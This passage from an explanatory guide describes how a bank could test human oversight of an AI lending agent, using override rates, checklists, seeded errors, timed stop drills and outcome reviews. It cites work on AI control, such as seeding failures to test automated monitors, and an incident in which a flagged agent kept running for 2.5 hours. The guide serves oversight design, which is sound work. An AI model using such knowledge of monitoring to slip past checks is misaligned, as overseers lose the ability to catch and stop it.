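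Loan applicants are in the same position. If B discovers that its software entered false zeros throughout March, its contract may require B to tell the bank, but the dozen applicants whom the bank wrongly refused aren't parties to that contract. A confidentiality clause could discourage the bank from telling them what went wrong.

Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authority, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. This would help applicants if someone stole their passport scans, but probably wouldn't help with a false zero, which involves no breach of security.

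The bank can fill part of the gap itself. It can insist that confidentiality clauses let it explain a fault to an applicant, and promise in its own loan terms to contact anyone whose decision a fault may have changed. In some countries, including England, two companies can give an outsider the right to enforce a term of their contract. B would probably refuse to give applicants this right, since the bank handles 10,000 applications a month and any of those applicants might sue. A promise from the bank is more realistic, because it made the decision and has the applicants' addresses.

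## Testing whether oversight works

The bank's records for October show that an officer opened and signed each of the 10,000 recommendations, but they would look the same if the officers had read only one line of each file. The signatures also don't prove human involvement in the legal sense. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), points out that routine approval with no influence on the result doesn't count.

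An override rate is more informative, but it depends on the system's accuracy as well as the officers' attention. If the officers override 100 recommendations, or 1%, at least three situations could explain that rate.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Overrides that correct an error | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful officers | 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
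| Accurate system, officers who override at random | 100 | 1 of 100 | 198 |
| Less accurate system, inattentive officers | 500 | 100 of 100 | 400 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing it. The comparison identifies such an operator, but not the officers in the second row, whose override rate exactly matches the error rate.

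Speed and confidence are also poor measures of whether oversight works. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a new way of displaying an agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

### Checklists and the Gaube template

An auditor could use a checklist instead. The EDPS (2026) has one for human intervention in automated decisions. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers training, escalation procedures, logs, performance indicators and the authority to override.

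Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that checklists, though efficient, can certify oversight that doesn't work. An auditor could tick the item on automation bias once the officers have watched a ten-minute video. The alternative is to observe overseers at work and count the errors they catch, but this costs much more and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest adding such a test where the checklist gives no clear result. The bank should start with the checklist, because ten of its officers have no override button and testing how well they use one would be pointless.

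The template by Gaube and colleagues requires descriptions, which are harder to fake than ticked boxes. The bank would describe the lending task, the agent, its users and the organisation around them. For each level of oversight, it would record the overseers' goals, tools, abilities, authority and reporting lines. It would then describe what they monitor and how often, how they assess risk and make decisions, and how they can intervene.

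Teams of co-authors with knowledge of each field completed the template for four uses.

| Use | What the AI system does | A weakness the exercise identified |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Transcribes recorded interviews and scores applicants from 0 to 100 | Two overseers may each leave a problem to the other |
| Air traffic control | Predicts flight paths and recommends ways to avoid collisions | Controllers and supervisors may be unclear about who is responsible |
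| Insulin delivery | Adjusts doses using a glucose sensor | Patients may trust the pump over their own symptoms |
| Head scans | Flags suspected bleeding and moves urgent scans up the list | Staff may rely on incomplete performance figures |

In the hiring case, the risk emerged when the team wrote down the overseers' roles and decision thresholds. Gaube and colleagues don't say which two overseers they mean, but the completed form suggests how it could happen. The hiring manager can see that the software has badly transcribed one applicant with an accent, while a technician watches error rates across all applicants. The manager may assume the technician will deal with the transcription, and the technician may be waiting for the manager to report it. At the bank, a loan officer and a risk analyst could each leave D's rejections of people with two surnames to the other.

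These trials tested whether the template was usable. Nobody measured whether overseers caught more errors afterwards or whether harm fell. The people who completed the forms had also helped write the paper. The air traffic control form lists safety incidents and late arrivals as measures, but gives no results. For the bank, a completed template is most useful as a list of claims to test. If an engineer is listed as able to halt D's agent, someone can ask the engineer to do it and time how long the agent takes to stop.

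### Seeded errors in the review queue

A seeded error is a known mistake that the bank inserts on purpose to see whether its officers catch it. The bank can't look up the answer elsewhere, because most research on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. A test would go as follows:

1. **Choose the errors.** Engineers take old applications with known correct answers, change the names and give each a realistic fault, such as a misread payslip, an outdated debt at C or a false zero from B.
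2. **Insert each fault where it would arise.** If they change the score before it reaches A's model, the agent will write a persuasive recommendation around it. Changing only the final recommendation would leave a file that contradicts itself, which is easier to spot.
3. **Mix the files into the queue**, along with unaltered ones. Officers know that the bank runs tests, but not when.
4. **Block the consequences.** The payment gateway and the mail system reject the test files, and C and D agree not to add them to anyone's history.
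5. **Score the answers.** An officer has to flag the file for the right reason.
6. **Tell the officer the result.**

The measures are the hit rate for each type of error and the false-alarm rate on the unaltered files.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes seeding flaws across everything the agents do, including work that no person reviews. At the bank's approval gate in the earlier example, reviewers stop 96 of the 200 harmful actions, or 48%, partly because the selection rule leaves 40 out of their queue. A test that seeded flaws only in that queue would give 60%, the share they stop of the 160 harmful actions they see.

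### Twenty-nine out of twenty-nine

If an officer's true detection rate is *p*, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of catching all *n* seeded errors is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For an officer who detects 90% of errors,

0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.047.

An officer who detects 90% of errors would catch all 29 in a test less than 5% of the time, and a worse officer would do so even less often. If an officer catches all 29, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence that the officer's true detection rate is at least 90%. With 28 errors, the chance is 5.2%, which is slightly too high. The same conclusion requires a test with 46 errors if the officer misses one, and 61 if the officer misses two.

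NASA uses the same number to test people who inspect parts for cracks and other flaws. Its standard method requires 29 flawed specimens to demonstrate 90% detection with 95% confidence.

Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* notes that an inspection that meets this standard may still miss about one flaw in ten. At the bank, that would be 10 wrong recommendations a month. Many good officers would also fail the test. Someone with a true detection rate of 95% would catch all 29 only 23% of the time, so the bank shouldn't discipline anybody for missing one.

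If the officers catch about 60% of errors, nearly all of them will fail, and the bank will want an estimate of the catch rate instead. Thirteen officers with 29 seeded errors each give 377 results, enough to estimate the team's average to within about 5 percentage points. The errors must be in 377 different files, because if all thirteen officers reviewed the same 29, the results would mostly reflect those particular files. AFGROW, a website for engineers who study cracks in aircraft, similarly explains that inspecting the same cracks repeatedly is not equivalent to inspecting more cracks.

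To extend these calculations from seeded errors to real ones, the bank has to assume that the seeded errors are, as a group, as hard to detect as the real ones, and that officers work as they normally do. The first assumption is likely to fail where two companies' components meet. The bank's engineers can produce misread payslips on their own, but they need C's help to imitate an outdated entry. If they seed only payslips, officers who catch 90% of those and 30% of C's errors will appear to have a detection rate of 90% instead of 60%.

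Missing information is another type of error that is easy to leave out of a test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions, made by deleting something from the paper. The test covered only software, but a human officer might also find a debt missing from the file harder to notice than a wrong figure.

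### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport where software inserts a stored image of a weapon or other prohibited item into the X-rays of about 3% of cabin bags. When screeners report a suspicious item, the software immediately tells them whether it was a test. The data cover four years, 728 screeners and 1,199,838 test images.

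The airport wanted to compare screeners with each other, which takes more tests than checking one person against a fixed standard. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

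The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners with better scores on the test images were more likely to find these items, which is good evidence that the method measures a real skill. But screeners overall found only 79% of the real items on average, a lower rate than on the test images. Scores on the test images also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the images. The bank should therefore replace its seeded errors often, and trust the scores more for comparing teams or months than for estimating how many real errors get through.

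Feedback can mislead people too. Screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the software tells them it contains no test image. Similarly, an officer who flags a real error and learns that the file wasn't a test might drop a correct suspicion. The bank should give feedback only after someone has checked the file.

Seeding also makes errors more common, and people detect common targets more reliably than rare ones. Each officer reviews about 770 files a month, of which about 8 contain real errors. Adding 29 seeded errors in one month would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 1% to almost 5%, which would probably make officers seem better at catching errors than they normally are. Adding 8 a month would raise the share to only 2%, but it would take nearly four months to reach 29 seeded errors and more than two years to reach 214.

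The 377 reviews would take the officers about 75 hours. If an engineer needed an hour to prepare each file, preparation would take about five times as long. NASA avoids testing every inspector by publishing the flaw sizes that most qualified inspectors can detect with a given method. The bank could likewise test a sample of officers, though it would learn little about the others individually.

AI companies seem to be behind airports in testing oversight. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo has seeded failures into agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers came close to such a test. US clinical laboratories, by contrast, must process samples whose correct results they aren't told alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

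### A timed stop drill

Noticing a fault is of little use unless the bank can act before harm occurs. For a payment, that means within the 10 minutes that the gateway holds it. A drill measures how long the bank takes to act and what keeps running afterwards.

Before the drill, the engineers place harmless markers wherever work can queue, such as a €1 payment to the bank's own account, a letter addressed to the bank and a test request at D. Then, without warning the staff on duty, they make the agent enter a wrong account number on another test payment and start timing. The staff respond as they would in an emergency and contact all five vendors. The engineers note when each vendor reports a stop and the time of the last activity from its component in the bank's own records. Afterwards they check which markers moved, restart the system and look for duplicate payments.

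The results might look like this, in minutes after the fault began:

| Component | Staff act or call | Vendor reports a stop | Last activity in the bank's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment gateway (the bank's own) | 7 | – | 8 |
| A (model) | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| B (agent platform) | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| C (credit score) | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| D (identity check) | 14 | 30 | 95 |
| E (hosting) | 16 | 25 | 25 |

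The drill succeeded in the narrow sense that the payment stayed in the bank. But D's activity continued for 65 minutes after D reported a stop, because the specialist firm's agent was still working on a passport. An average over the six rows would hide this gap.

A drill also has to continue until everything has stopped. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed and Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. A drill that ended when the review began would have missed those 2.5 hours.

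An hour's pause costs the bank about €300, so most of a drill's expense is staff time and any vendor fees. If the bank's audit rights don't cover drills, it has to negotiate the right to run them separately.

Drills tend to make the bank look faster than it is. Staff decide quickly when a mistaken stop has no consequences, and a vendor's support desk may answer sooner if it knows the date. A drill with a single fault also doesn't show what happens when hundreds of alerts arrive at once, so the bank should sometimes test that too. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, as Anthropic's reviewers do, the backlog would take years to clear.

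Drills are also too rare to show that stopping is reliable. By the same calculation as for the seeded errors, four successes in four drills rule out only a success rate below 47%.

### Outcomes with and without review

Officers could do well on both tests and still make the bank's decisions worse. France's data-protection authority, CNIL (2024), also warns about this risk of human intervention.

The bank can check this without leaving any applicant unreviewed. It already has the agent's recommendation for each file, which is the decision it would have made without an officer. Review can improve or worsen the results only where the officer overrode the recommendation, so a panel of experienced staff reassesses those files without seeing the recommendation or the officer's decision.

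Suppose the panel finds the same pattern as in the earlier example, with 30 overrides that corrected an error and 50 that replaced a correct recommendation. The difference is (50 − 30) / √80, or about 2.2 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At 45 minutes a file, the panel needs 60 hours to review all 80 files.

This comparison doesn't show how many errors the officers missed. The other 9,920 files contain 70 errors, but the panel would need 750 hours to review a random sample of 1,000 and would find about seven. Seeding files with errors is a quicker way to find out what officers miss.

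The panel can also be wrong. If it relies on the same outdated score from C, it will count a correct override as a mistake, so it needs the entries behind the score or evidence from another source. The bank must save the agent's first recommendation before an officer corrects the income figure and reruns the assessment, or the officer's improvement will look like the agent's own work. A simple count treats a needlessly refused mortgage the same as a needlessly refused €500 loan, so the bank should weight the results by the harm to the applicant.

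Even a good comparison doesn't fully show what would happen if the officers left. The engineers may have set the agent to refuse doubtful applicants because they knew a person would review each refusal, and they might choose a different setting if nobody did.

### When to test again

Langer and colleagues leave open how often a company should repeat such tests, and whether a system update or a change of staff should trigger one. Testing everything after every change isn't realistic. With 20 actions per application, a single fault can occur in 20 places, and two faults in 190 pairs of places. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reliable coverage of agents' behaviour costs more than most deployers can afford. The bank therefore has to choose its tests based on what each change could affect.

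| Event | What may change | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A replaces its model version | The kinds of mistakes in the recommendations | The fixed set of difficult applications, then seeded errors of any new kind |
| B redesigns the review screen | What officers notice and how much work an override takes | Seeded errors on the old and new screens |
| C changes its formula | What a given score means | Seeded errors in the score, and the overrides that follow |
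| The bank gives the agent a new tool | The actions it can take and the work that continues after a stop | Seeded harmful requests at the approval gate, and a drill that includes the tool's vendor |
| A vendor retires a component | The fallback becomes the normal system | All three tests on the replacement, before the switch if possible |
| The bank retires the agent | Officers have to work without it | Officers' unaided assessments, and whether any old credential or queue is still active |
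| Officers leave or their workload rises | Skill and time per file | Seeded errors |

The bank needs regular tests too, because some vendors change their components without notice. In the head-scan example by Gaube and colleagues, senior staff review performance weekly or monthly, and again after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update. In their stricter air traffic control example, changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses them.

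A vendor's notice period may be too short for a full test. If each bank officer reviewed 8 seeded errors a month, the 76 days' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor would be enough time for about 20 errors per officer, fewer than the 29 the test requires. The thirteen officers together would review about 260, so the bank could judge the team but not each member. If a vendor gives no notice, the bank can restrict the agent to small loans until it has results.

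### What to do after a failed test

The bank should set the pass mark and the consequences before the test, because afterwards somebody will find a reason to keep a profitable system running. It should also limit repeat attempts. An officer with a true detection rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of catching all 29 errors in one attempt, but a 38% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

The right response to a failed test depends on why the reviewers failed it. European rules require extra training for airport screeners who score below a threshold, which makes sense if their colleagues catch the same items. If all thirteen loan officers miss C's outdated entries, the files probably lack the information they need, which more training won't supply.

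*Narrower use* is often the quickest remedy. The bank could keep the agent for applicants whose credit entries it can see, and have officers assess the rest by hand. In the head-scan example, a hospital committee limits the AI tool to certain groups of patients.

If the bank chooses *added safeguards*, it continues the use but changes the system around it. It could show C's entries on the officers' screen, or have software compare the score with recent bank statements. After the failed stop at D, it could prevent D from passing documents to another firm's agent. Each safeguard needs its own test with new seeded errors, since officers will remember the old ones.

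*Withdrawal* is appropriate if the bank can't reach the pass mark by a fixed date. Immediate withdrawal is appropriate if the harm is severe and nobody can stop it in time. The bank may be able to withdraw only the component that failed, for example by lending without C's score. If it has to withdraw the whole agent, it must also stop accepting most new applications until it has a replacement or more staff.
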